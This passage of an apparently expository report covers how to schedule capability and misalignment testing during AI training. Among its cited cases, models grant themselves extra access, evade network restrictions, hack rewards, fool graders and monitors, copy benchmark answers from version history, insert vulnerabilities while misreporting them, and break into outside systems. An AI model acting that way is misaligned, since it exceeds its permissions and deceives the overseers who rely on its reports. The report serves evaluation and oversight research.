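The survey criticizes almost all early-warning research for finding signals only in hindsight. A progress measure, for instance, tracks how much of a mechanism has formed, but researchers usually work out the mechanism from the finished network and then apply the measure to old checkpoints. The survey does describe cases outside grokking in which a mechanism forms before the capability appears. In one, attention to grammatical structure appeared before the model improved on a grammar test, and suppressing that attention delayed the improvement. This makes it more likely that the attention helped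 cause the improvement, but nobody predicted when the improvement would happen before seeing it, so the result isn't a forecast.

### A monitor for misalignment during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is a change in behaviour more than a gain in ability, but the evaluator has the same problem of deciding which checkpoints need an expensive test. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built a monitor for it:

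1. Choose seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For each, give the original model instructions that express the trait and instructions that contradict it, and record the average difference in its internal activity. This gives seven directions.
2. At every checkpoint, run 115 neutral prompts through the model and measure how far its average activity has moved along each direction.
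3. Feed the seven numbers to a statistical model, fitted to earlier fine-tuning runs, that predicts the share of misaligned answers. Raise the alarm if the prediction exceeds 6 per cent.

On 468 checkpoints from three new datasets, the monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous ones (1.8 per cent) and raised 5 false alarms among the 251 safe ones (2.0 per cent). A monitor based on training loss missed 47 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints, and one that used seven random directions missed 44 per cent. All five false alarms came in runs that later became misaligned.

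The monitor gave almost no advance warning, so its signal mostly doesn't meet the definition of a precursor. Of 24 runs that became misaligned, it raised the alarm before the behaviour changed in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. The average lead was 0.4 steps, with checkpoints ten steps apart.

The monitor is still a very good screening test because it only has to read the prompts and do some arithmetic, whereas a behavioural test requires the model to write answers and another model to grade them. Most of the monitor's work is in calibration, which uses 48 fine-tuning runs and graded answers. A developer who fine-tunes often can spread that work over many runs.

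The results were much worse when conditions differed from the calibration runs:

| Change | Dangerous checkpoints missed | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| None, apart from new data | 1.8% | – |
| Reworded instructions for finding the directions | 8.8% | 4.6% |
| Updating all the weights instead of a small added set | 21.7% | 8.9% |
| A larger Qwen model | 100% | 16.4% |
| A model already misaligned at the start | 100% | No reliable setting |

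The adjusted figure for updating all the weights is optimistic, because the researchers used the test results to choose the new threshold. The monitor also needs examples of the behaviour it is meant to detect. When the calibration data left out harmful advice, the monitor still missed only 7.6 per cent of dangerous checkpoints, because another dataset had made every model misaligned. When the calibration data left out that dataset too, the monitor missed 68 per cent.

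### Forecasts from fine-tuned and smaller models

Another approach is to bring the emergence forward artificially. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning on a task makes weaker models succeed at it, and that more fine-tuning data moves the point of emergence further forward. They used this to predict when a model would succeed without fine-tuning:

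1. Take checkpoints that still score at chance, and fine-tune copies of each on different amounts of task data.
2. For each amount of data, find the pretraining loss at which the fine-tuned copies start to beat chance.
3. Fit a curve, E(D) = k(log D)^α + C, where D is the number of fine-tuning examples, E is that loss, and k, α and C are constants to be estimated.
4. Follow the curve down to the handful of examples that an ordinary prompt would contain. The result is the loss at which the capability should emerge without fine-tuning.

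Researchers used checkpoints with 3 billion parameters to predict when models with 7 and 13 billion would emerge on four benchmarks. Every prediction was within 0.1 nats of the true loss. They also left out later checkpoints to measure how early the method worked. The models that gained the ability had used more training compute than the last checkpoint needed for the forecast: 4.3 times as much on a general-knowledge exam, 3.9 times on school mathematics, 2.3 times on judging grammar and 1.9 times on common-sense questions.

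Checkpoints from a single run are enough to fit the curve, so an evaluator could try this during training. If those margins held within a 100-day run, the evaluator could forecast an emergence on day 100 by about day 23 in the best case and day 53 in the worst. That is far more notice than an induction-head precursor gives, and the forecast doesn't require understanding the mechanism.

The dates would be rough, however. Snell and colleagues forecast that Meta's LLaMA 2 models would begin to solve a hard set of programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest model in the family has 70 billion, so they couldn't test the forecast. The forecast put only 0.15 nats between 70 billion and 325 billion parameters, so an error of 0.1 nats could mean a large error in model size.

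They also warn that fine-tuning may help less with agents, which have to combine many skills. To test for dangerous capabilities this way, the developer would have to deliberately train copies of the model to do the dangerous thing. Those copies need strict security, although their scores would also indicate what a thief could do with the stolen weights.

Two other methods measure very small amounts of progress. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, which estimates very small success rates precisely enough to predict larger models' performance from smaller ones. The general idea is to keep sampling until the model succeeds. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, that takes 10,000 attempts on average, which is affordable for short answers. At the same success rate, a single success on a hacking task would cost about $100,000, based on AISI's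 $10 an attempt.

*Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) used models of up to 1 billion parameters to predict the reasoning scores of models of up to 32 billion. It measured how well the small model predicts worked solutions written by a frontier model, giving more weight to the parts that matter for the task. This method ranked training datasets using less than a hundredth of the compute that the best alternative needed. But it requires a frontier model that can already write good solutions, so it can't forecast an ability that no model has yet.

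### Should precursors replace some behavioural tests?

Internal signals take little compute to read, and some give warning that behavioural tests can't. Cutting back on frequent behavioural testing to spend more on these precursors would be worthwhile only if four conditions hold, and the evidence that they do is uneven.

Forecasting a capability from a precursor requires knowing what the precursor is. Researchers had worked out the mechanism for continuing a repeated sequence years before Howe's forecasts, but Howe accepts that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor. This is the hardest condition to meet, because researchers usually find a precursor by studying a model that already has the capability. Fine-tuning avoids this problem when there are good training examples for the task, which is more likely for writing exploits than for working alone for a month.

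A precursor has to take little compute to measure, and at each checkpoint it usually does. Calibrating it is harder because that requires many training runs. Howe could train more than a hundred small models on one consumer graphics card, but a developer has one frontier run and can't repeat it 30 times with different seeds. Runs in which the capability is blocked from forming are just as hard to get. Some may already exist, since Barez and colleagues describe models of 6.9 billion parameters whose developers filtered hazardous biology out of the training data. Researchers could use these models to check whether a proposed biology precursor stays absent when the capability can't form.

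The precursor also has to be specific to the capability. A developer can tolerate some false alarms if an alarm leads only to more testing. With 20 precursors, each with a 9 per cent chance of a false alarm per run, the evaluator would expect 1.8 false alarms per run. At $25,000 for each full evaluation, these would cost about $45,000 of the $750,000 budget in the earlier example. A failure rate like the ten out of ten in Howe's altered language would cost far more. A large model trained on varied text has many uses for almost any component, so a precursor could appear without the capability.

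Finally, the signal has to keep working when training changes. Howe's ratio worked across several settings, but the monitors tuned on ordinary grokking runs did not, and the trait monitor could fail completely on a new model. A change in design can even remove the precursor. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers built the previous-token step directly into the attention mechanism. One-layer models then gained an ability they otherwise never develop, and an alarm set to detect a previous-token head might never have gone off.

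Precursors are much better suited to deciding when to run behavioural tests than to replacing them, because the absence of a precursor is poor evidence that the capability is absent. Suppose an evaluator tests for one capability every fifth day of a 100-day run, and a precursor on day 40 predicts that it will emerge between days 44 and 54. Testing daily from day 45 to day 54 adds eight tests to the 20 already scheduled. At $250 per test, the total is $7,000, compared with $25,000 for daily testing throughout the run. If the forecast is right and the tests are accurate, the average delay between emergence and detection is half a day, the same as with daily testing. If the capability emerges without the precursor, the evaluator still detects it within five days.

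## Looking for capabilities nobody has named

An evaluator can choose a precursor or write a test only for a capability that someone has already thought of. Targeted testing checks for capabilities named in advance, and every schedule so far divides effort among such tests. Surveillance testing is broad observation meant to reveal capabilities that nobody has named. It is hard to budget for because nobody knows how much there is to find. Ecologists have argued about how to choose between these two approaches since at least 2006, and three of them expressed the choice as a formula.

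### The ecologists' dispute

Nichols and Williams (2006), in *Monitoring for conservation*, argue that monitoring should start from hypotheses about how a population will respond to management. Their example is the North American programme for mallard ducks. Each spring, managers compare an aerial count with the predictions of four rival models of how hunting and crowding affect the population. They then give more weight to the models that predicted well, and use the weighted models to set the hunting rules.

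Surveillance programmes instead track many species in case one of them declines. Nichols and Williams object that a statistically significant decline often takes several years to detect, during which the risk of extinction can grow. Even then, managers know there is a problem but not what would fix it, so they need a second study. The two together can easily cost more than one programme designed around possible remedies. Nichols and Williams also suspect that calls for more baseline data are sometimes made to put off a hard decision.

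They accept that surveillance has found things nobody expected, such as the decline of farmland birds in Britain. But targeted programmes do this too. The survey behind the mallard rules also revealed an unexpected decline in pintail ducks.

Wintle, Runge and Bekessy (2010), in *Allocating monitoring effort in the face of unknown unknowns*, argue that the important questions are how much surveillance raises the chance of catching a surprise, and how much is at stake if nobody catches it. In their best examples, surveillance helped more to confirm surprises than to discover them. Tasmanian wildlife staff had run roadside spotlight surveys since 1975, without disease in mind. When facial tumours began killing Tasmanian devils, researchers could use those counts to measure the decline without waiting for a new study. In the eastern United States, property owners first noticed white-nose syndrome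 in bats, and existing bat surveys then showed how badly and how quickly numbers were falling.

### A formula for dividing the budget

Wintle and colleagues suppose that a manager has a budget B, spends v of it on targeted monitoring and spends the rest on surveillance. The expected net benefit is

V(v) = R[1 − (1 − q₁(v))(1 − q₂(B − v))] − fC(1 − p₁(v))(1 − p₂(B − v))

Each symbol has a fairly natural counterpart in model training:

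| Symbol | In conservation | In a training run |
|---|---|---|
| B | Monitoring budget | Testing budget |
| v | Spending on targeted monitoring | Spending on tests for named capabilities |
| R | Reward from managing a known problem better | Harm avoided by finding a named capability in time |
| q₁, q₂ | Chance that targeted monitoring (q₁) or surveillance (q₂) earns that reward | Chance that targeted testing (q₁) or surveillance testing (q₂) finds the named capability in time |
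| f | Chance that an unforeseen threat emerges | Chance that a dangerous capability nobody listed emerges |
| C | Loss if nobody detects the threat | Harm if nobody detects the capability |
| p₁, p₂ | Chance that targeted monitoring (p₁) or surveillance (p₂) detects the threat | Chance that targeted testing (p₁) or surveillance testing (p₂) detects the capability |

The first term is the reward multiplied by the chance that at least one programme earns it. The second is the expected loss from a threat that both programmes overlook. Multiplying the chances of failure assumes that the two programmes fail independently. The formula also assumes that detecting a threat is enough to avert it, which is generous in either field.

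Setting v to zero and then to B shows when it is better to spend everything on surveillance than everything on targeted work:

p₂ − p₁ > (R / fC)(q₁ − q₂)

All four probabilities are for the full budget. How much better surveillance has to be at catching surprises depends on how much worse it is at the known job and on how the known reward compares with the expected unforeseen loss.

The worked example is a threatened insect with about 200 colonies. Good management would add 10 colonies (R), and an unforeseen catastrophe, which has a probability of 0.01 (f), would destroy 100 (C). With $100,000, targeted monitoring alone gives an expected gain of 7.0 colonies, and surveillance alone gives 2.05. The best plan is to spend 57 per cent on targeted monitoring and the rest on surveillance. A manager with less than about $70,000 should spend it all on targeted monitoring, because surveillance becomes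 worthwhile only once further targeted spending has almost stopped helping.

The 57 per cent figure is weaker support for surveillance than it looks, because nearly all the value of surveillance in the example comes from a second chance at earning the known reward. Targeted monitoring has at most an 80 per cent chance of earning that reward, and surveillance has at most a 30 per cent chance. Using both raises the chance to 86 per cent, a gain worth 0.6 colonies. Surveillance also has at most a 5 per cent chance of detecting the catastrophe, which is worth at most 0.05 colonies because the expected loss is one colony.

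Making the catastrophe more likely doesn't change the all-or-nothing choice. At f = 0.01, the condition requires p₂ − p₁ to exceed 5, which is impossible for a difference between probabilities. At f = 0.1, the difference has to exceed 0.5. Even if the catastrophe were certain, the difference would have to exceed 0.05, which surveillance this weak can't achieve.

### When the unforeseen loss is very large

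An insect species can lose only the colonies it has, but the harm from an unnoticed capability has no such obvious limit. To see how the best division changes, suppose that each kind of testing does only its own job, so that p₁ and q₂ are zero. Suppose also that both have diminishing returns:

q₁ = 0.8 × (1 − e^(−v/a)) and p₂ = 0.2 × (1 − e^(−(B − v)/a))

The best spending on targeted tests is then

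v = B/2 + (a/2) × log(0.8R / 0.2fC)

as long as this lies between zero and B. The next table uses the $750,000 budget from the start of the report and invented values for the rest: a is $150,000, R is $10 million and f is 5 per cent.

| Harm from an unnoticed capability (C) | Targeted testing | Surveillance testing |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 94% | 6% |
| $100 million | 71% | 29% |
| $1 billion | 48% | 52% |
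| $10 billion | 25% | 75% |

Each tenfold increase in either C or f moves 23 percentage points of the budget to surveillance. When C is $100 million, a developer with a budget below about $312,000 should still spend all of it on targeted tests, the same pattern as with the insects.

The developer can estimate q₁ roughly from the calculations of delay and miss probability in earlier sections, and R from the harms it has already described in its thresholds. The other quantities are much harder to estimate. Wintle and colleagues suggest estimating f and C from the record of past surprises, and think that f could be right to within a factor of ten. But if both f and C could be ten times too high or too low, the 29 per cent in the table could be anything from nothing to 75 per cent. The record is also short for frontier models, and each new model may be capable of worse surprises than those on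 record.

The hardest quantity to estimate is p₂, the chance that surveillance detects something nobody has thought of. Anthropic tested its training monitor and found that it caught about 90 per cent of a varied set of reward hacks, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. One hack it didn't reliably catch was stating a wrong answer so confidently that the grading model accepted it. The test covered only problems that someone had already described. The detection rate for unforeseen problems is probably lower, and nobody can measure it directly.

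The formula is therefore more useful for debating a budget than for setting one. A developer who allocates nothing to surveillance is implicitly claiming that fC is small or that p₂ is close to zero, and colleagues can ask them to justify that claim.

### Reading what the model does in training

Reinforcement learning produces a huge number of transcripts as a by-product, so much of the data for surveillance already exists, and the main effort is in reading it. When Anthropic reviewed a sample of the transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview's training, Claude Opus 4.6 summarised them and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Researchers then read the summaries and related transcripts.

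Besides the attempts to get round network restrictions, the review showed that in about 0.2 per cent of episodes the model gave itself more access when something blocked it. For example, it got from a restricted graphical interface to a command line, or recovered information deliberately hidden from it as part of the task.

The size of the sample determines how rare a behaviour the developer can find. For a 95 per cent chance of including at least one example, the number of transcripts must be about three divided by the behaviour's frequency, so a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 episodes requires 30,000 transcripts. During internal use, Anthropic saw earlier versions of the model insert vulnerabilities into software and then report them as if they had been there all along. It estimated that such clearly dishonest behaviour occurred in under 0.0002 per cent of completions, so a developer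 would need at least 1.5 million transcripts for the same chance of finding an example.

Sampling also delays detection. If a developer reads 300,000 transcripts spread evenly over a 100-day run, and a new behaviour starts on day 60 at a rate of 1 in 10,000, the developer will read the first example about 3.3 days later on average. If the developer recognises only one example in five as important, the average delay rises to about 17 days.

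Recognising an unnamed capability is difficult because a reader with a fixed list of warning signs is doing targeted testing. *SearchArt* (2026), a paper on training a search agent, concluded that fixed rules couldn't cover every reward hack because the model's behaviour kept changing during training. The developers built an automated auditor that revises its own criteria and undoes any revision that fails its checks.

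Reading transcripts can also settle whether a rising score reflects a real gain. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) analysed about 11,000 attempts from one training run, along with transcripts from before and after it. The trained model made 41 tool calls per task, up from 31 before training, and wrote more than twice as much reasoning. The paper attributed the change to legitimate exploration rather than reward hacking.

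### Looking for differences between models

Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, avoid the need for a list by looking for whatever one model does more than others:

1. Split each transcript into single actions, such as running one command.
2. Have a language model summarise each action without the details of the particular task.
3. Place the summaries on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together.
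4. At every point on the map, subtract the average density of the other groups' actions from the density of this group's.
5. Show a person examples from the places where the difference is largest.

In the Commit0 benchmark, agents rewrite code that the benchmark's developers have removed from a project. The map showed a cluster of actions in which one model, MiniMax-M2.5, looked through the project's version history and copied the original code. Nobody had reported this flaw before. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50 to 18.8 per cent, and the scores of four other models fell by about 12 points each.

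An automated judge might have missed this trick. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 the same trick on another benchmark, the model classified the action as routine until they gave it a report describing the problem.

Reviewers using the tool reached a confirmed case within about four actions on each of three benchmarks, while random sampling took 6, 29 and 91 actions. To measure this, the researchers needed to know what counted as a confirmed case, so the figures are little evidence of how long it takes to recognise something new.

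The same method could compare each checkpoint with the one before it, although Zhong and colleagues didn't try this. It should suit sudden emergence, because a behaviour that appears suddenly would change more between neighbouring checkpoints than one that spreads slowly. An evaluator could also compare each checkpoint with a much older one to look for slower changes.

### Letting another model propose the tests

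Transcripts show only what the training tasks give the model a chance to do. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes a way to look further, in which one model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another, the "subject". The scientist receives a random selection of earlier tasks, proposes a new kind of task with code to score it, and discards the proposal if it is too similar to the closest earlier tasks. The subject then attempts the task several times, and the program records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a failure.

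With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 broad groups, at about $0.10 per task. People judged 92.2 per cent of the tasks to be clear and valid. About a fifth of the proposals were still new at the end, so the search was far from exhausted. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row.

This costs far less than a $25,000 full evaluation, but it has two weaknesses for finding dangerous capabilities. The scientist's own abilities limit what it can propose, and it may be an older and weaker model than the subject. The automatic scores also agreed least with human judgement on the hardest tasks, where a new capability is most likely to appear.

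Later projects changed how the search works. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) adds to the same prompts a request for tasks that separate models with different levels of expertise. *ProbeLLM* (2026) divides a limited budget between exploring widely and searching near failures it has found. An evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities would want to search near unexpected successes instead.

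Developers use similar methods to look for bad behaviour. Anthropic ran 2,300 sessions in which an investigator model probed Mythos Preview. The sessions started from about 1,150 largely handwritten scenarios, so people had already decided much of what to look for. OpenAI lets its auditor agents change the task and the environment after seeing how the model responds. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost data.

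Once a scientist model has built a collection of tasks, an evaluator can keep those the current model fails and run them on later checkpoints. A broad collection like this, or an existing one such as BIG-Bench, can detect a sudden gain in a skill nobody had thought to list. But with 1,330 tasks and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate on each, every checkpoint would produce about 13 false alarms. Retesting each positive with fresh questions would reduce that to about one every eight checkpoints, if the errors are independent.

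### Discoveries by accident

Some discoveries come from people using the model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that did not show up in the company's evaluations or training metrics. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overly familiar, and a safety researcher who had noticed odd metaphors asked colleagues to count them. The count showed that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent.

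The company found the cause of the habit months later, when it got worse. A "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. In training, the reward for that personality had favoured answers that mentioned such creatures, and the habit had then spread to answers without the setting.

Goblins are harmless, and like most of the other discoveries in this section, they are a behaviour, not a new ability. Some of these behaviours depend on ability, since a model has to be fairly good at hacking to get round a network restriction. But there is no well-documented case of surveillance during training revealing a dangerous capability that nobody had already listed. Such capabilities may be rare, the lists may be good, or surveillance may be poor at finding them. The record is too short to show which explanation is right.

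### Data that nobody acts on

Nichols and Williams's complaint that surveillance produces data without decisions is a serious one for AI developers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests that should have been sealed off from the internet. The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic did not begin reviewing its 141,006 stored test runs until 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar case. By the next day it had found all three incidents, in records that had been stored for up to three months.

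That first search missed a set of transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, among them. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. The review found nothing else as serious.

These events support both sides of the ecologists' dispute. For months the transcripts did no good, as Nichols and Williams would expect. But once the company had a specific question, data it had collected for another purpose provided the answer within about a day, much as the spotlight surveys did for the Tasmanian devil.

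In other cases people saw the signs but didn't know what they meant. While monitoring Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic saw reward hacking that loosely resembled the reckless behaviour that later appeared in internal use, but it wasn't clear how this would carry over to real work. OpenAI saw the goblins in November 2025 and didn't find them especially alarming. GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time the company understood the cause.

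The delay that worries ecologists is easier to avoid in model training. A conservation manager who spots a possible decline may need years of further counts, whereas an evaluator can test stored checkpoints the same day. The follow-up still needs money and someone responsible for it. Multiplying p₂ in the formula by the chance that anyone acts on a discovery accounts for this. If the developer acts on only one discovery in four, the best share for surveillance in the $100 million example falls from 29 to 15 per cent.

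A better response is to decide on the follow-up in advance, as with any other trigger. The developer could require every finding that reviewers rate as surprising to lead, within a few days, to either a new targeted test or a written reason for dismissing it. Both companies already do some of this. OpenAI turns its auditors' confirmed findings into fixed evaluations when the findings reveal a gap, and Anthropic has added a misconfigured hacking exercise to its pre-release tests. During a training run, the evaluator can try the new test on stored checkpoints to find out when the behaviour began, then add the behaviour to the list of named capabilities.

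## When the capability, the training and the tests all keep changing

A list of named capabilities, and the tests for them, soon go out of date. The standard theory of change detection assumes that nothing else changes until the event of interest occurs. During training, however, models improve steadily, developers alter their methods and evaluators replace their tests. Results are non-stationary when their statistical properties change over time even though the event has not occurred. Four kinds of change cause different problems:

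| What changes | Assumption that fails | False alarms | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model improves steadily | The success rate before emergence is constant | Become more frequent | Grows if the evaluator raises the alarm level to compensate |
| The developer changes the training recipe | Earlier results predict later ones | Cluster just after the change | Grows while the evaluator learns the new baseline |
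| Progress speeds up | A fixed interval covers a fixed amount of progress | Increase if forecasts use the old trend | Stays the same in days, but the model gains more in that time |
| The meaning of a score drifts | Equal scores mean equal ability | Follow leaked questions or better elicitation | Grows with saturation or deliberate underperformance |

### Ordinary progress sets off the alarm

The earlier CUSUM keeps a running total of evidence that success has jumped from 2 to 20 per cent and raises an alarm when the total reaches 13.8. If the criterion for emergence is 20 per cent and success rises gradually through ordinary progress without reaching it, every alarm is false. The table gives approximate waiting times before an alarm for a model that stays at each success rate.

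| Success rate | Average questions to a false alarm | Days, at 50 questions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | More than 10 million | More than 200,000 |
| 4% | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| 6% | 2,600 | 50 |
| 8% | 470 | 9 |

If the success rate climbs steadily from 2 to 12 per cent over a 100-day run, the evaluator can expect a false alarm a little after the middle of the run. Raising the alarm level is a poor solution because doubling it roughly doubles the delay in detecting a real jump, and a model at 8 per cent would still set off a false alarm every five or six weeks.

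### Correcting for a moving baseline

One remedy is to forecast the success rate at each checkpoint and look for departures from the forecast. The evaluator fits a trend to past results, preferably on the ability scale from item response theory, where steady progress is closer to a straight line. The CUSUM compares each answer with two rates, the forecast and the rate that a jump would produce. On the ability scale, the jump from 2 to 20 per cent is as large as one from 8 to about 52 per cent, so a jump of that size would be easy to detect if the forecast were 8 per cent.

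The forecast gets worse the further ahead it reaches. If n evenly spaced results each have noise of size σ, the typical error of a straight-line forecast m checks ahead is

σ √(1 + 1/n + 12(m + (n − 1)/2)² / (n(n² − 1)))

When a straight-line trend is fitted to 20 evenly spaced past results, the standard error of its prediction is 1.10σ for the next check, 1.27σ for ten checks ahead and 1.84σ for 30 ahead, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in a single result. Updating the trend at every check keeps this error small, but a capability that emerges over several weeks then becomes part of the trend and may go undetected.

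Robust change detection is designed for the hardest case, so it doesn't require a forecast of how the results will change. *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Sampling Control* (Hou, Bidkhori and Banerjee, 2024) covers the case where an observer knows only a family of distributions that the results might follow after a change. Its method tunes the CUSUM to the "least favourable" member of the family, the one for which evidence tends to build up most slowly. Evidence of any other change in the family then builds up at least as fast. The method can also skip observations while the evidence is weak, as DE-CuSum does. On public health data from the start of a pandemic, it performed nearly as well as a version that used every observation.

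Hou and colleagues assume that the observer knows the distribution before the change and that it stays fixed, which is the assumption that steady progress breaks. For right-or-wrong answers, though, an evaluator can apply the same idea to the baseline by choosing the highest success rate that ordinary progress might plausibly reach. If the real rate is lower, there will be fewer successes and false alarms will be rarer still. The price is a longer delay for a jump to 20 per cent:

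| Highest ordinary success rate allowed for | Information per question, nats | Approximate delay in questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.30 | 46 |
| 6% | 0.11 | 123 |
| 10% | 0.044 | 311 |

Allowing for a baseline of up to 6 per cent therefore makes detection take almost three times as long, even if the actual baseline never exceeds 2 per cent. The protection also ends once ordinary progress takes the model above 6 per cent.

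The evaluator can also discount old results. In exponential smoothing, the evaluator moves the baseline a fixed fraction λ of the way towards each new result. With daily checks and a λ of 0.1, the baseline lags only one point behind a success rate that rises by 0.1 percentage points a day. But the baseline also adjusts to a real emergence. After a sudden jump, it moves about half of the way to the new level in seven checks and 90 per cent of the way in 22. If success instead climbs by 18 points over 36 days, the gap between the results and the baseline never exceeds five points, so the evaluator may never raise an alarm.

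The evaluator can reduce this problem by re-estimating the baseline from older results. For example, the baseline could be the average of the ten daily checks that are between 20 and 29 days old. A jump then stays fully visible for 20 days. With ordinary progress of 0.1 points a day, this baseline is about 2.5 points too low, but the evaluator can correct for that by estimating the trend. Until the run has enough results to fill the window, the evaluator needs a baseline from another source, such as an earlier run.

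All these corrections help detect unusual progress, but a model can also become dangerous through ordinary progress. The evaluator should therefore keep a separate alarm at a fixed level, such as a 20 per cent success rate confirmed on fresh questions, and never adjust it to follow the trend.

### When the training recipe changes

Past results become a poor guide to future ones when a developer changes the mix of training data, increases the amount of reinforcement learning or alters the model's design. Howe's grokking monitors failed under altered training for this reason, and the reduced survey designs for Scott Reef lost more information when bleaching and cyclones occurred in new combinations.

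Pretraining loss is one measure that can mislead after such a change. In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its base models' loss. Zvi notes in his commentary, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they were almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A developer who scheduled tests by pretraining loss would have seen little reason to run any during those years. The loss also depends on the data and the tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens), so changing either can change the loss even if the model's ability stays the same.

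A developer knows when the training recipe changes, but not when a capability will suddenly emerge. The evaluator can therefore test the last checkpoint from the old recipe thoroughly, then give the first few checkpoints from the new one extra questions and start a new baseline. The risk is that a capability that emerges while the evaluator is collecting the new baseline becomes part of it. Comparing the new baseline with the old checkpoint's results would expose such a capability if the jump were large.

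A new training recipe may also make emergence more likely. If the daily chance of emergence quadruples, the evaluator should, by the earlier square-root rule, test twice as often until the results stabilize.

### A calendar interval covers more progress each year

METR summarises how well a model works on its own as a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If the doubling time is d months, the horizon grows over t months by a factor of

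2^(t/d)

The next table compares this pace with two earlier METR estimates, 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and 131 days (about 4.3 months) for models since 2023.

| Doubling time | Growth in three months | Growth in six months | Time to grow by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold | 4.1 months |
| 4.3 months | 1.6-fold | 2.6-fold | 2.5 months |
| 3.6 months | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 2.1 months |

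A three-month interval between tests now covers about as much progress as a six-month interval did at the old pace. A developer who wants each interval to cover the same amount of progress should therefore set it in doublings and convert it to months using the latest estimate of the doubling time. But these figures come from comparing successive models, so they don't show how fast a capability grows within one training run.

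The time a test takes also matters more. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, one evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, because staff have to set up access, choose a scaffold, rerun failed attempts and check for reward hacking. At the current pace, the frontier time horizon grows by about 9 per cent in two weeks.

The doubling time is a sounder basis for a schedule than the horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, that would make the date on which models reach a given task length more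 than four months earlier or later.

### Detecting that progress has sped up

To shorten the interval in time, the evaluator has to notice that the pace has changed. This is harder than detecting a jump, because a model on a faster trend is at first barely ahead of the old one. Suppose the new trend gains an extra δ units of ability a year, results arrive at a rate of n a year, and each has noise of size σ. After t years the gap from the old trend is δt, and the evidence has added up to about

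nδ²t³ / 6σ²

The delay is therefore proportional to (σ²/nδ²)^(1/3). Halving it takes eight times as many results.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with simulated data in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Their method uses an S-shaped curve, similar to the one in item response theory, to place models and benchmarks on one scale, so it can compare models evaluated on different benchmarks. It then fits two straight lines to the abilities of the leading models over time, chooses the date where the lines meet, and signals an acceleration if the second line is steep enough compared with the first.

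In one example of their simulation settings, 600 models appear over ten years, and each takes a random quarter of the 30 benchmarks. That makes about 4,500 scores before the researchers discard any that are too high or too low. The real dataset had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. With moderate noise and every model speeding up, the method detected a doubling of the pace two to three months after it began. At 60 models a year, about 10 to 15 new models would have appeared by then.

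The formula partly matches these results. With Ho and colleagues' example settings (δ = 0.55, σ = 0.05, n = 60) and 5 nats of evidence, it gives a delay of about two months. It predicts that an eightfold increase in noise makes the delay four times as long, and in the simulations the delay became 4.1 times as long. But it also predicts that a fourfold acceleration takes about half as long to detect as a twofold one, whereas Ho and colleagues found only a small difference.

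The larger problem is false alarms. When the simulated pace did not change, the method still signalled an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average, with a range of 14 to 54 per cent. If there is a 20 per cent chance that progress has sped up, and the method always detects a real acceleration, an alarm would be right only about 40 per cent of the time. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to look more closely, and 40 per cent is enough to justify that. They also suggest that better statistical methods, including sequential tests, could reduce the false alarms.

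On real data, the method found that progress had become 1.95 times as fast in April 2024. This is just below the twofold threshold, so the rule would not have raised an alarm. An evaluator who wants to catch a doubling should set the threshold well below two and accept more false alarms.

A more recent case shows how hard it is to tell an acceleration from a jump. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* covers METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Evaluations scheduled by raw compute would therefore not have become frequent enough.

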